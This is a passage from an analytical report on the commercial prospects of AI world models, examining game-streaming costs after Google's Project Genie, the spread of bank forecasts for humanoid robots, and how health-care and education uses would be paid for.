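Studios might instead spend the savings on making more games. But players have limited time and don't seem short of things to play. According to gamedevreports, Newzoo found that 64 percent of the hours people spent playing on PCs in 2025 went to games released before 2019. A new game has to take hours from those older games, from other new games, or from television and sleep. More games would raise the industry's revenue only if people spent more on games in total, whether the extra money came from existing players, new players or spending that used to go on other entertainment.

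A start-up may be able to capture little of the games industry's revenue growth. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) calculates that the industry grew by $9.7 billion in 2025 and that Chinese publishers took about $6.9 billion of that. The rest went to Roblox and to the fees that console makers charge. Chinese players spend 84 percent of their game spending on Chinese-made games, so a Western company selling generated worlds would find the Chinese market hard to enter.

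### Project Genie and the fall in game shares

Investors had a chance to react to a world model in games on 29 January 2026, when *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States could create and explore worlds generated by Genie 3. Users described a place or uploaded a picture and could then move around in it. Google presented it as an experimental prototype, and *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds* (Particle.news) reported a limit of 60 seconds per session.

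The next day, shares in game companies fell sharply. In afternoon trading, Take-Two, the owner of *Grand Theft Auto*, was down 10 percent, Roblox more than 12 percent, and Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, 21 percent, according to Reuters' first report, *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model* (Kachwala, 2026). They closed down 7.9, 13.2 and 24.2 percent respectively, according to Peters, in *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*. Unity fell as low as $27.80, from $38.40 the evening before. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie* called this a 35 percent drop, but the two prices give 28 percent.

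Shareholders were lowering their estimates of these companies' future profits, not forecasting sales of world models. Unity, which sells tools for making games, lost about three times as much as Take-Two, which sells the games. This suggests that shareholders were more worried about AI replacing the tools than about players deserting the big titles. If they had expected cheaper production to make publishers richer, Take-Two's shares should have gone up.

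One day's trading is weak evidence, and William Blair analyst Dylan Becker told Bloomberg that the concerns were "overblown". But Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* found that investors were still wary in the following weeks, despite reassurances from analysts and games executives.

Google has improved the product since then. It opened Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026) and offered it to developers a day later, with a 720p picture and sound (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Sessions last about two minutes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). Google suggests using them to plan film scenes and make early game prototypes, which studios do before they have anything to sell.

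The developer version would not support a commercial game in any case. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) reports that a customer on the highest of three standard paid tiers can run ten sessions at once, so an eleventh player would have to wait. Each world is permanently lost when its session ends. Even on a fast connection, the picture takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press, which is too slow for most action games. Meanwhile, the industry was counting on *Grand Theft Auto VI*, a game made in the old, expensive way, for 2026. Newzoo called it "the year's defining commercial catalyst" in the report that GamesBeat describes.

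### What an hour of play costs

Google limited Project Genie's first sessions partly because each one occupied a dedicated chip, Particle.news reported. Odyssey likewise described using one Nvidia H200, costing up to $40,000, for each user. An extra hour of play in an ordinary game costs the publisher almost nothing, because the player's own console or phone does the computing.

An H200 at that price, used constantly for five years, costs $0.91 an hour. But players mostly log on in the evening, and at 30 percent use the hardware alone costs about $3.04 per hour of use. The operator can't easily fill the quiet hours with players in other time zones, because distance adds delay. According to 凤凰网, control of a Genie 4 world stutters when the round trip to the server takes more than 150 milliseconds, and Google serves the model only from data centres in the United States. The operator could lower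 the cost by using idle chips for other work, such as training models.

McKinsey estimates that an hour of play is worth $1.50 on PC and console and $0.46 on mobile. A generated world at $3.04 an hour costs about twice what a PC or console game brings in, and more than six times what a mobile game does. Better software may close the gap for PC and console fairly soon. If one chip could serve two players at once, the cost would fall to $1.52 an hour for each player. Mobile would need about seven players per chip to break even on hardware, before app stores take up to 30 percent of in-game purchases.

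Heavy players make it harder for a flat monthly fee to cover costs. Somebody who plays five hours a week uses about 22 hours of chip time a month, which costs about $66 at 30 percent utilization. The average paying gamer spends $119.70 a year on games, according to Newzoo. The AI Ultra plan, which Sherwood News reported at $125 a month when Project Genie began, costs more than that every month, though it includes much else.

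Genie 4's price is far above any of these costs. 凤凰网 puts it at about $6.05 per minute of generated video, or $363 an hour, which is about 240 times the $1.50 that McKinsey thinks an hour on a PC or console is worth. This is Google's price to developers, and its own costs may be much lower. If a session ran on one chip as expensive as an H200, the price would be about 120 times the hardware cost at 30 percent use. Google may use several chips per session, or charge a lot to keep demand within what it can serve. If the price halved every year, it would take about eight years to reach $1.50, which is past PitchBook's date of 2030. If it fell tenfold a year, it would take less than two and a half years.

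A studio can avoid needing a chip for every player by generating a world once, during development, and shipping it as an ordinary game that runs on the player's machine. A few hundred dollars of computing is negligible when spread over a million copies. But the world model is then a production tool, sold in the market that Bellomo calls modest. Its seller could get a share of what players spend only if the model generates worlds while people play, which requires a chip for every player.

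The closest existing business to live-generated worlds is cloud gaming, in which a distant server runs a conventional game and streams the picture to the player. BCG expects cloud gaming to grow from about $1.4 billion in 2025 to $18.3 billion in 2030, though gamedevreports doubts it will grow that fast. If live-generated worlds earned $18.3 billion in 2030, that would be about 7 percent of PitchBook's $267 billion.

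## Humanoid robots: why bank forecasts differ so widely

A humanoid robot has arms, hands and usually legs, though sometimes wheels, so it can work in buildings designed for people. Forecasts of the annual market by banks and consultancies range from $15 billion to $9 trillion. All of them give a target year and most give a number of robots, so readers can compare their assumptions to see which one produces the gap.

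### The forecasts side by side

Goldman Sachs alone has published estimates of the 2035 humanoid robot market ranging from $6 billion to $154 billion. The higher figure, reported by Electrek (2022), was probably a "blue-sky" scenario in which humanoids catch on as smartphones did. In *Humanoid Robot*, Du and Isayama (2024) raised the bank's main forecast from $6 billion to $38 billion because AI had improved faster than they expected and the parts for a high-end robot had become about 40 percent cheaper in a year.

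Other forecasts for 2035 vary just as widely. In *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), the research firm Interact Analysis expects less than half of Goldman Sachs' figure. Barclays (2026) estimates the market could reach $200 billion. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, has a baseline of $300 billion and an optimistic case of $750 billion.

The trillion-dollar forecasts are for 2050. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts a market of more than $5 trillion by then, rounded from the $4.7 trillion in yearly revenue in *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). A year later the bank forecast $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts $7 trillion. RBC Capital's forecast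 is the highest, at $9 trillion plus about $3 trillion for software, as FNArena (2025) reported.

| Forecast | Target year | Robots | Market | Market per robot | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis, 2026 | 2035 | Over 700,000 sold that year | $15 billion | $21,000 | Revenue, not broken down |
| Du and Isayama, 2024 | 2035 | 1.4 million sold that year | $38 billion | $27,000 | Total addressable market |
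| Barclays, 2026 | 2035 | Not given | $200 billion | – | Not stated |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | 2035 | 10 to 30 million sold that year | $300–750 billion | $25,000–30,000 | Robot makers' sales |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | 2050 | 100 to 200 million sold that year | $2–4 trillion | $20,000 | Robot makers' sales |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $4.7 trillion | $4,700 | Replacement sales; unclear on repairs |
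| Morgan Stanley in CnTechPost, 2026 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $7.5 trillion | $7,500 | Total addressable market |
| Citi, 2024 | 2050 | Almost 650 million in use | $7 trillion | $10,800 | Not stated |
| RBC in FNArena, 2025 | 2050 | Not given | $9 trillion | – | Software is a further $3 trillion |

When a forecast counts robots in use, dividing the annual market by that count gives much less than the price of a robot, because owners replace only some of their robots each year. Even so, Citi's market per robot is more than twice that in Morgan Stanley's forecast from 2025. Citi's summary gives neither a price nor a method, so the difference could come from higher prices, shorter robot lifespans or service contracts.

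Morgan Stanley is inconsistent about what its $5 trillion figure counts. Its article's summary includes supply chains, repair and maintenance in the figure, but the main text adds them on top. On the bank's podcast, Adam Jonas, who led the research, described the figure as the replacement value of robots sold into a population of 1 billion (Jonas and Zhong (2025), in *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*). He then gave a figure he considers more meaningful, $40 trillion, based on 4 billion workers at $10,000 each. That is the pay of the whole labour force, including office workers, and it has the same weakness as Huang's argument from wages.

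### Rebuilding the $5 trillion

Jonas's description is enough to reconstruct the forecast:

yearly market = robots in use × share replaced each year × price + services

The figure of 1 billion robots comes from Morgan Stanley. Du and Isayama assume a robot lasts five years, so owners would buy 200 million replacements a year. With no revenue from services, the average price would have to be $23,500 for sales to reach $4.7 trillion. That fits the bank's price forecasts for 2050, which are $50,000 in high-income countries and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. The average would be close to $23,500 if about a quarter of the robots sold at the higher price and the rest at the lower one.

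Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Input changed | Original value | New value | Yearly market |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $4.7 trillion |
| Target year | 2050, 1 billion in use | 2035, 13 million in use | $61 billion |
| Adoption speed | 1 billion in use in 2050 | Five years slower, 315 million in use | $1.5 trillion |
| Price | $23,500 | $15,000 | $3 trillion |
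| Price | $23,500 | $50,000 | $10 trillion |
| Robot life | 5 years | 10 years | $2.4 trillion |
| Services | None | A third of robot sales | $6.3 trillion |

The target year affects the forecasts far more than anything else. With Morgan Stanley's own forecast of 13 million robots in use in 2035, its market estimate falls from $4.7 trillion to $61 billion, not far above Goldman Sachs' $38 billion.

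The $61 billion is too low, because the formula counts only replacements and most buyers in 2035 would be buying their first robot. If sales were growing by 40 percent a year, about 4.6 million of the 13 million robots would have been sold in 2035, for $107 billion. Prices will also be higher in 2035 than in 2050, but even at $100,000 a robot, the market would be about $460 billion, a tenth of the 2050 figure. For 2035, the two banks' figures therefore differ by a factor of somewhere between two and twelve. The 130-fold gap in headlines comes from comparing Goldman Sachs's $38 billion for 2035 with Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion for 2050.

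The other inputs matter when forecasts are for the same year. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from $4.7 trillion to $7.5 trillion without increasing the number of robots. If robots last five years, the new total implies an average price of $37,500. Robots could instead still cost $23,500 but last only about three years, or the bank could have started to count services. Actual prices have been falling. According to CnTechPost, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree now charges about $25,000 on average and has a gross margin of roughly 60 percent. Each robot therefore costs it about $10,000 to make, which leaves rivals room to undercut it.

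Including services can change a forecast's total as much as the assumed price can. RBC's forecast of $3 trillion for software would add a third to its figure for robot sales. Another broker in FNArena's article expects the hardware of all AI robots to bring in $25 trillion a year by 2050, and recurring services potentially twice that. Applying that ratio to the $4.7 trillion would triple the market to $14.1 trillion with the same number of robots.

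### Similar prices, very different numbers of robots

Forecasts of robot sales vary much more for 2035 than for 2050. The 2050 forecasts range from $2 trillion to $9 trillion, a factor of four and a half, and the 2035 forecasts from $15 billion to $750 billion, a factor of fifty. Almost all of the 2035 gap comes from the number of robots forecasters expect to be sold, which ranges from 700,000 to 30 million. The price is between $21,000 and $30,000 a robot in every 2035 forecast that gives enough information to calculate it.

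The closer agreement about 2050 is only slightly reassuring, because Morgan Stanley and Roland Berger both compare their totals with the car industry and may agree partly for that reason. Forecasts for 2035 depend on when the forecaster assumes sales will take off, and in a fast-growing market a difference of a few years multiplies the total.

Forecasters also have to decide who will buy the robots. Du and Isayama made a bottom-up estimate for car manufacturing and dangerous work such as mining and disaster rescue, and calculated that replacing 5 to 15 percent of the workers would take 1.1 million to 3.5 million robots. Annual sales of 1.4 million for five years would produce a fleet of 7 million, twice the upper estimate, so other buyers would have to take the rest. Goldman Sachs' public summary, *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024), projects that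 consumers will buy more than a million a year in just over a decade.

Morgan Stanley is much more cautious about homes. Jonas expects 80 million household humanoids in 2050, 8 percent of the total, and thinks a general-purpose home robot is about a decade away. Bank of America's analysts expect households to own 62 percent of 3 billion humanoids by 2060 (Huskey and Cook (2026), in *Physical AI, part 2*). That is 1.86 billion home robots, 23 times Jonas's figure for ten years earlier. A factory manager can compare a robot's cost with a worker's wage, but there is little evidence yet of what families would pay for help with chores such as folding laundry.

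### The S-curve and its ceiling

New products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off when most people who want one have it. Forecasters often draw this as an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N is the number of robots in use in year t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of adoption, and m is the year the market reaches half its ceiling. The slower adoption in the earlier table comes from a curve of this kind, with an assumed ceiling of 2 billion robots, that passes through Morgan Stanley's figures of 13 million in 2035 and 1 billion in 2050. Moving the curve five years later leaves 315 million robots in use in 2050 instead of 1 billion, and the market shrinks by two thirds.

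Early data cannot determine the ceiling, K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is so much larger than 1 that the formula is almost exactly K × e^(r(t − m)), which is plain exponential growth. A market with twice the ceiling and a slightly later midpoint would produce almost the same early numbers.

The first years of sales are a poor guide to how large the humanoid robot market will become. In 2026, Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations for 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and projected more than 50,000 shipments for 2026. Two S-curves for yearly sales can both pass through 16,000 and 50,000, even if one levels off at 2 million robots a year and the other at 200 million.

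| Year | Ceiling of 2 million a year | Ceiling of 200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 151,000 | 156,000 |
| 2028 | 412,000 | 487,000 |
| 2030 | 1.4 million | 4.7 million |
| 2035 | 2 million | 175 million |

Neither curve is a prediction, and both grow faster than most analysts expect. They differ by less than 4 percent in 2027, but by 2035 one market is almost ninety times as large as the other. Research firms' counts for 2025 already differ by far more than 4 percent.

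Analysts have been raising their short-term forecasts quickly. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, by June, to 50,000, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast worldwide shipments of over 510,000 in 2030. By September, IDC had raised this to more than 750,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). These revisions are good evidence that shipments are growing earlier than analysts expected, but not that the market will eventually be larger. Sales data can't show that, because it depends on how many jobs a humanoid could do, at what cost, and whether a simpler machine could do them more cheaply.

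### What has shipped, and to whom

Research firms disagree on how many humanoid robots have shipped. Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), while Counterpoint counted 16,000 and IDC more than 18,000. In August, TechNode (2026) reported an estimate of about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000. One difficulty is deciding which robots to count. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China leaves out prototypes and robots that a maker uses itself, but other firms may include them.

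Shipments are growing very fast by every count. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Another quarter at that pace would bring the year's total to over 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

Revenue is harder to estimate. The Next Web reported that Morgan Stanley puts the worldwide market at about $3 billion in 2025. Dividing that by Omdia's figure of 13,000 robots gives about $230,000 each, but Unitree, one of the two biggest sellers, charges around a ninth of that. The $3 billion must either include more than the price of the robots shipped that year or be based on a different count.

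For scale, factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, and 5 million are now in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. Interact Analysis expects humanoids to earn roughly that much in 2035, and Roland Berger's baseline is 18 times as much.

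Most humanoids don't yet do the work these forecasts are about. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025. Counterpoint still put entertainment, data production and research above 60 percent in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Factories install about 300,000 industrial robots every six months. The August estimate in TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but it probably counts robots rented out to dance at shopping centres as commercial.

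Roland Berger's study describes deployments as "measured in dozens rather than thousands", presumably because it counts only robots doing regular work. Interact Analysis attributes current demand to small-scale deployments, subsidies and strategic partnerships.

When a company buys humanoids to record training data, the seller books real revenue, but the buyer is investing in robots that don't exist yet. These orders would stop if the prospects for those robots worsened, whereas a warehouse that had saved money with its first ten robots would still want more. DIGITIMES reports that growth is now shifting to shops, theme parks and public spaces, where the customers at least want the robot itself rather than the data it records.

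### Whether the robots can do the work

Shipment figures don't include how often the robots succeed, which decides whether the first customers buy again. Errors compound over a job with many steps, so a robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a ten-step job only about 60 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes about 90 percent of those jobs.

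A robot's failures can cost more than the robot itself, so of two robots with the same price, sometimes only the more reliable one is worth buying. Suppose a robot moves 60 boxes an hour and a worker needs three minutes to sort out each mistake. If the robot fails with 2 percent of the boxes, it takes up 3.6 minutes of the worker's time every hour, so one worker can look after 16 robots. If it fails with 20 percent, one worker can't keep up with two.

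Analysts' assessments in 2026 are mixed. Roland Berger judges that robots are approaching human level on tasks in controlled environments but need another five to ten years for open-ended ones. Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) reports that the AI models humanoids depend on still fall short of people at two basic skills, finding the relevant object in a scene and working out how to handle it. The bank's forecast for 2035 appears unchanged. It expects Korean companies to have a part in 412,000 humanoids, 30 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 1.4 million, the same as it forecast in 2024.

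Reliability is also a problem, as advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use, according to Roland Berger. The firm expects the hand actuators (the motors that move the fingers) of a full-sized robot to cost $1,400 in 2035, out of $11,000 for all its parts. If they still lasted only a year, an owner would buy four extra sets over a five-year life, for $5,600. Parts suppliers would benefit, but the robot's advertised price would understate the cost of owning it.

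### What part belongs to world models

Goldman Sachs' analysts consider the shortage of physical training data the main bottleneck, and world models could matter most here. Training a robot requires recordings that match its sensor readings with its motor actions. Few such recordings exist, so people have to make them, often by steering a robot through the task by remote control.

A world model can help by generating synthetic training data. From one recording of a robot putting a cup on a shelf, it could produce a thousand variations with different cups, shelves and lighting for the robot's control software to train on. The physics has to be right, and the motor commands have to match the scenes. If a glass in the video slides without friction, the robot learns a grip that will drop real glasses.

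Engineers can also use a world model to test control software. They might run a new version through 10,000 simulated shifts overnight and try only the best candidates on real machines. The simulation must rank the versions in the same order as their real-world performance, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

The third use is planning, as in the example of the car and the child. Many humanoids now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement. Counterpoint describes a trend towards combining these with world models, so that the software also predicts what will happen next. The firm believes this makes robots more robust and better at tasks with few or no examples, but its report contains no success rates to support that.

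IDC's account of the 2026 humanoid half-marathon in Beijing has firmer results, though not for learned world models in particular. Some robots ran faster than people, and 38 percent of the teams used fully autonomous navigation. IDC attributes the better movement to extensive training in simulation, recordings of human motion and continued tuning in the real world. Since the teams used all three, we can't tell from the race how much simulation contributed. Running is also easier to simulate than handling objects, because the simulation mainly has to model the robot's body and the ground. Roland Berger concludes that simulation speeds up training but can't replace real data, because simulations still differ from the real world.

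A convincing test of a world model would compare two copies of the same robot. Both train on the same 100 hours of real recordings, and the second also trains on data from the world model. Each then attempts 100 tasks in rooms it has never seen. If the first succeeds 60 times and the second 78 times, the gain is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A buyer would also want a third copy, trained on the same 100 hours plus as many extra hours of real recordings as the world model's budget could buy. If that robot succeeds 80 times, the world model improves the robot but isn't worth its price.

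Even a large gain would give world models only a small part of the humanoid market. In Roland Berger's optimistic case for 2035, parts account for $223 billion of the $750 billion market, and assembly and related costs for up to $113 billion. That leaves at least $414 billion, or $13,800 a robot, which presumably has to cover all software and training, development, distribution and the robot maker's profit. RBC expects $1 to be spent on software for every $3 spent on robots. If that ratio held in 2035, Goldman Sachs' forecast of $38 billion in robot sales would imply about $13 billion in software sales. If a fifth of that went to world models, which is a guess, their sellers would have about $2.5 billion in revenue.

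Much of that might never reach an independent seller. In May 2026 the robot maker UBTech launched its own world model, Thinker-WM, to avoid the cost of collecting data with real robots, according to CnTechPost. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, is also developing its own AI models. Roland Berger expects the leading manufacturers to keep their training data private as a competitive advantage, which would make it harder for outside companies to build better models.

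PitchBook's forecast for a neighbouring market is much smaller. Wright and colleagues put AI for warehouse automation and robotics at $6.5 billion in 2025 and $13.4 billion in 2030, growing 16 percent a year. The market already has customers, including Amazon and Walmart, and warehouse work is among the most promising kinds of work for robots. If the same growth continued for another twenty years, a generous assumption, the market would reach about $260 billion in 2050, roughly a nineteenth of Morgan Stanley's original $5 trillion forecast for humanoids. The comparison is inexact because PitchBook covers one kind of workplace and Morgan Stanley covers nearly all of them.

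World models don't depend on humanoids, however, since a wheeled robot or a fixed arm can use one just as well. Citi's *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) warns that the human shape may not suit many uses of physical AI, partly because of battery power and dexterity, and expects competition in warehouses to depend on the software that coordinates the robots. If the owners of the 5 million industrial robots now in use paid $500 a year per robot for better simulation, the sellers would earn $2.5 billion a year, as much as from the hypothetical share of the humanoid market that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2035.

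## Health care and education: who would pay, and for what evidence

World-model companies name health care and education almost as often as robots, but they rarely give a dollar figure for either. Cameron listed both among the possible uses of Odyssey's models, and Nvidia included health care in its $50 trillion. Wright and colleagues sized 14 AI markets for PitchBook, but only the gaming estimate is for world models. Two of the other estimates are for health care, covering drug discovery tools and AI in radiology, and none covers education.

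One reason is that world models are a long way from sales in both sectors, so forecasters have hardly any revenue to extrapolate from. In her essay *From Words to Worlds*, Li puts creative tools first, because people can already use them, and robotics second. She leaves health care and education to a section headed "The Longer Horizon". Zidan and colleagues likewise describe medical imaging and educational measurement as underexplored uses of world models.

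The buyers are also harder to predict than gamers, who pay for what they play. A patient may benefit from software that a doctor chooses and an insurer pays for, and pupils use software that a school district buys with tax money. A product can greatly help patients or pupils and still fail because the organisation that would pay for it gains nothing from it.

### What the builders propose

Li's suggestions for health care include modelling how molecules interact, helping radiologists spot patterns in scans, and monitoring patients with sensors. In education, she imagines students exploring the machinery of a cell or walking through historical events, and surgeons and engineers practising difficult skills in simulation. She gives no market figure for any of these.

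Some items on the list don't need a world model. Finding a tumour on a scan is recognition, because the software labels an image without predicting the effect of any action. Predicting how the tumour would respond to each of two drugs does fit the definition.

Among health care uses, rehearsing an operation best fits the definition of a world model. A surgeon about to remove part of a liver could load the patient's scans, try the cut in two places and compare how much the simulated organ bleeds. The scans supply the state, the cut is the action, and the bleeding is the prediction. For training, the same simulator could run on invented patients, including emergencies that a junior surgeon might otherwise first face on a night shift.

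*National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes SurgWorld, a model that generates realistic surgical video for training surgical robots because real footage is scarce. Tran calls these capabilities a long-term aspiration. Surgery is harder to simulate than warehouse work because tissue, unlike a box, stretches, tears and bleeds when a robot handles it. The three-way comparison suggested for humanoids would also work here, with surgical footage as the training data.

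The most ambitious proposal is a model of the individual patient. Nabla (2025), whose software writes up doctors' notes in more than 150 health systems, announced its partnership with AMI Labs by promising "FDA-certifiable" AI that can act on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration clears or approves medical devices but does not certify them, so Nabla is committing to less than the phrase suggests. Nabla expects world models to add repeatable decisions, "what-if" analysis and better handling of continuous signals such as heart rate. According to Tran, AMI's kind of model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, and in early benchmarks such models matched generative ones with 1.5 to 6 times less training data. This would matter in hospitals, where data is expensive to collect.

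Nabla's argument about regulators is weaker. The company believes that a model with an explicit internal state would leave an audit trail. But Tran explains that the internal predictions of AMI's kind of model become readable only when engineers connect them to a particular task. An inspector who asked why the software had recommended a drug might get a long list of numbers. Repeatability helps the inspector reproduce the recommendation, but the recommendation could still be wrong.

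Learning what treatments do from hospital records is harder still. Suppose doctors give a drug to the 100 sickest patients on a ward, of whom 40 die, and withhold it from 100 milder cases, of whom 10 die. Without the drug, 50 of the sickest patients would have died, so it saved ten lives. But if the records don't include a good measure of how ill each patient was, a model trained on them would predict that the drug quadruples the risk of death. A carmaker can correct this kind of error by trying a manoeuvre on a test track, but a hospital usually needs a randomized trial.

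### What the total spending hides

The world spends roughly a tenth of its GDP on health, or more than $10 trillion a year, and about half as much on education. If a forecaster treated both sectors as the market for world models, as PitchBook did with video games, the total addressable market would be about $15 trillion. Even a modest-sounding 1 percent share would be about $100 billion from health care and $50 billion from education.

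Most of that money pays nurses, doctors and teachers, and much of the rest goes on medicines and buildings. A bottom-up estimate for one proposed use, surgical training, is much smaller. If the world had 100,000 surgeons in training, and their hospitals paid $5,000 a year for each of them to practise in a simulator, the market would be $500 million, or 1/200 of the health-care figure. Both inputs are guesses, but a sceptic could count the trainees and ask hospitals what they spend on simulators now.

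New rules could change that answer faster than technology could. Airlines buy flight simulators partly because aviation regulators accept simulator sessions in place of many hours in a real aircraft. If the bodies that license surgeons required 50 hours of simulated practice, every training hospital would need a simulator, whether or not it saved money. Forecasters who rely on such a rule should say so and give the date they expect it.

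### How a medical product gets paid

A company that wants to sell patient-specific rehearsal in the United States first has to deal with the FDA. Software that recommends where to cut a particular patient is probably a medical device, while a simulator that trains surgeons on invented patients generally isn't, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device without a predecessor needs a fuller review, and the riskiest devices need clinical evidence that they are safe and effective. A model that predicts how one patient will respond to treatment has few obvious predecessors, so it may need one of these more demanding reviews.

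FDA clearance allows a company to sell a product but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays hospitals a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, depending mainly on the diagnosis. It pays a temporary extra amount for some new technologies, but otherwise the hospital pays for new software out of the same fixed sum. Doctors usually bill by code for services outside a hospital stay, so a new kind of software needs a billing code, an insurer willing to cover it and a price that makes it worth using.

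In a hypothetical case, a hospital receives a fixed $15,000 for each operation, and 5 percent of patients have a complication that costs the hospital $10,000 to treat. Rehearsal software costs $400 per operation and reduces complications to 4 percent. The hospital avoids one complication in every 100 operations, which saves it an average of $100 per operation, so it loses $300 each time it uses the software. The software would have to cut complications to 1 percent to pay for itself.

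The smaller improvement is also harder to prove. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 6,700 operations with the software and 6,700 without to reliably detect a fall from 5 to 4 percent, but only about 280 in each group to detect a fall from 5 to 1 percent. A start-up with a modestly useful product therefore needs a more expensive trial and has a weaker case to make to the hospital afterwards. An insurer might still pay a separate fee. At $400 an operation, it would spend $40,000 for each complication avoided with the smaller improvement, which could be good value if the complication often kills or disables people.

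Hospitals may also get similar software from their existing suppliers. Wright, who covers health care for PitchBook, lists Nabla among the leading makers of AI scribes, note-writing tools that have won more customers than any other kind of health-care AI. But Epic and Oracle, which sell hospitals electronic records systems, are adding their own scribes, and Wright expects second-tier scribe companies to sell themselves at steep discounts. Nabla would have to sell its world-model products to the same hospitals.

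### AI in radiology as a comparison

Radiology is a useful comparison because software that reads scans is already on the market, with regulatory clearances, paying hospitals and what Wright and colleagues call "existing reimbursement traction". They estimate its total addressable market at $5 billion in 2025 and $20 billion in 2030, which is growth of 32 percent a year. Investors put $1.3 billion into the field from 2022 to 2025. The table doesn't include actual sales, so the $5 billion figure is not evidence that hospitals spent that much in 2025.

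The 2030 figure is easier to judge per scan. Suppose a hospital group reads 200,000 scans a year, and AI saves its radiologists one minute on each. That frees about 3,300 hours, or what two radiologists work in a year. If each costs $500,000 a year to employ, the saving is $1 million, or $5 a scan, and the group would pay no more than that. It would get the money back only by leaving two posts empty or reading more scans with the same staff. At $5 a scan, sellers would need 4 billion scans a year to reach $20 billion, or one for every two people on Earth. If this row covered only the US, as the table's label says, that would be about 12 scans a year per American.

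Sellers could charge more if the software did more. An AI system that read normal scans without a radiologist would replace the whole reading fee, and one that gave doctors new information might earn its own fee. PitchBook's report mentions Heartflow, which recently won FDA clearance for a new version of its analysis of plaque in the heart's arteries. The company's best-known software builds a model of a patient's coronary arteries from a CT scan and calculates how blood flows through them. It is one of the closest things on sale to a simulation of an individual patient, though it uses the equations of fluid dynamics rather than a learned world model. Insurers pay for it, so surgical rehearsal could in principle earn a separate fee too. But Heartflow had to win that payment for one organ and one medical question, and a company selling a general model of the body would probably have to win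 payment separately for each use.

### From $1.6 billion to $60 billion in drug discovery

Drug discovery has the fastest forecast growth in PitchBook's table. Wright and colleagues expect the TAM for AI drug discovery tools to rise from $1.6 billion in 2025 to $60 billion in 2030. The arithmetic is correct, since a 37.5-fold increase over five years is about 106 percent a year, but the market would have to more than double each year on average.

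The reasoning is that AI will raise the success rate of clinical trials from 8 to 17 percent, which will lead to more trials and more spending on the services that support them. The 8 percent figure is sound. *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that 7.9 percent of the candidates that enter Phase I, the first stage of testing in people, eventually win approval. It also reports that a drug takes more than ten years to reach the market and costs up to $2.83 billion in research and development, including work on new uses and dosage forms after approval.

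A higher success rate doesn't by itself lead to more trials. At 7.9 percent, companies must start testing about 13 candidates for each approved drug. At 17 percent they need about 6, so they could bring the same number of drugs to market with fewer than half as many first trials. Spending on trials would rise only if the better odds persuaded companies to start many more programmes, which could happen because more projects would be worth funding. But Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports survey data suggesting that new programmes could grow by a little over 10 percent in three to five years. The data also suggest that spending on technology and laboratories could add about $1 billion, while PitchBook's forecast requires more than $58 billion.

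The $60 billion total is also large compared with what the industry spends. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. At $2.83 billion each, they would cost $142 billion to develop, so the total is 42 percent of that. The TAM may include ordinary trial services as well as AI tools, since Wright and colleagues mention those services in their explanation. If so, much of the $60 billion would go to clinics and testing laboratories unrelated to AI.

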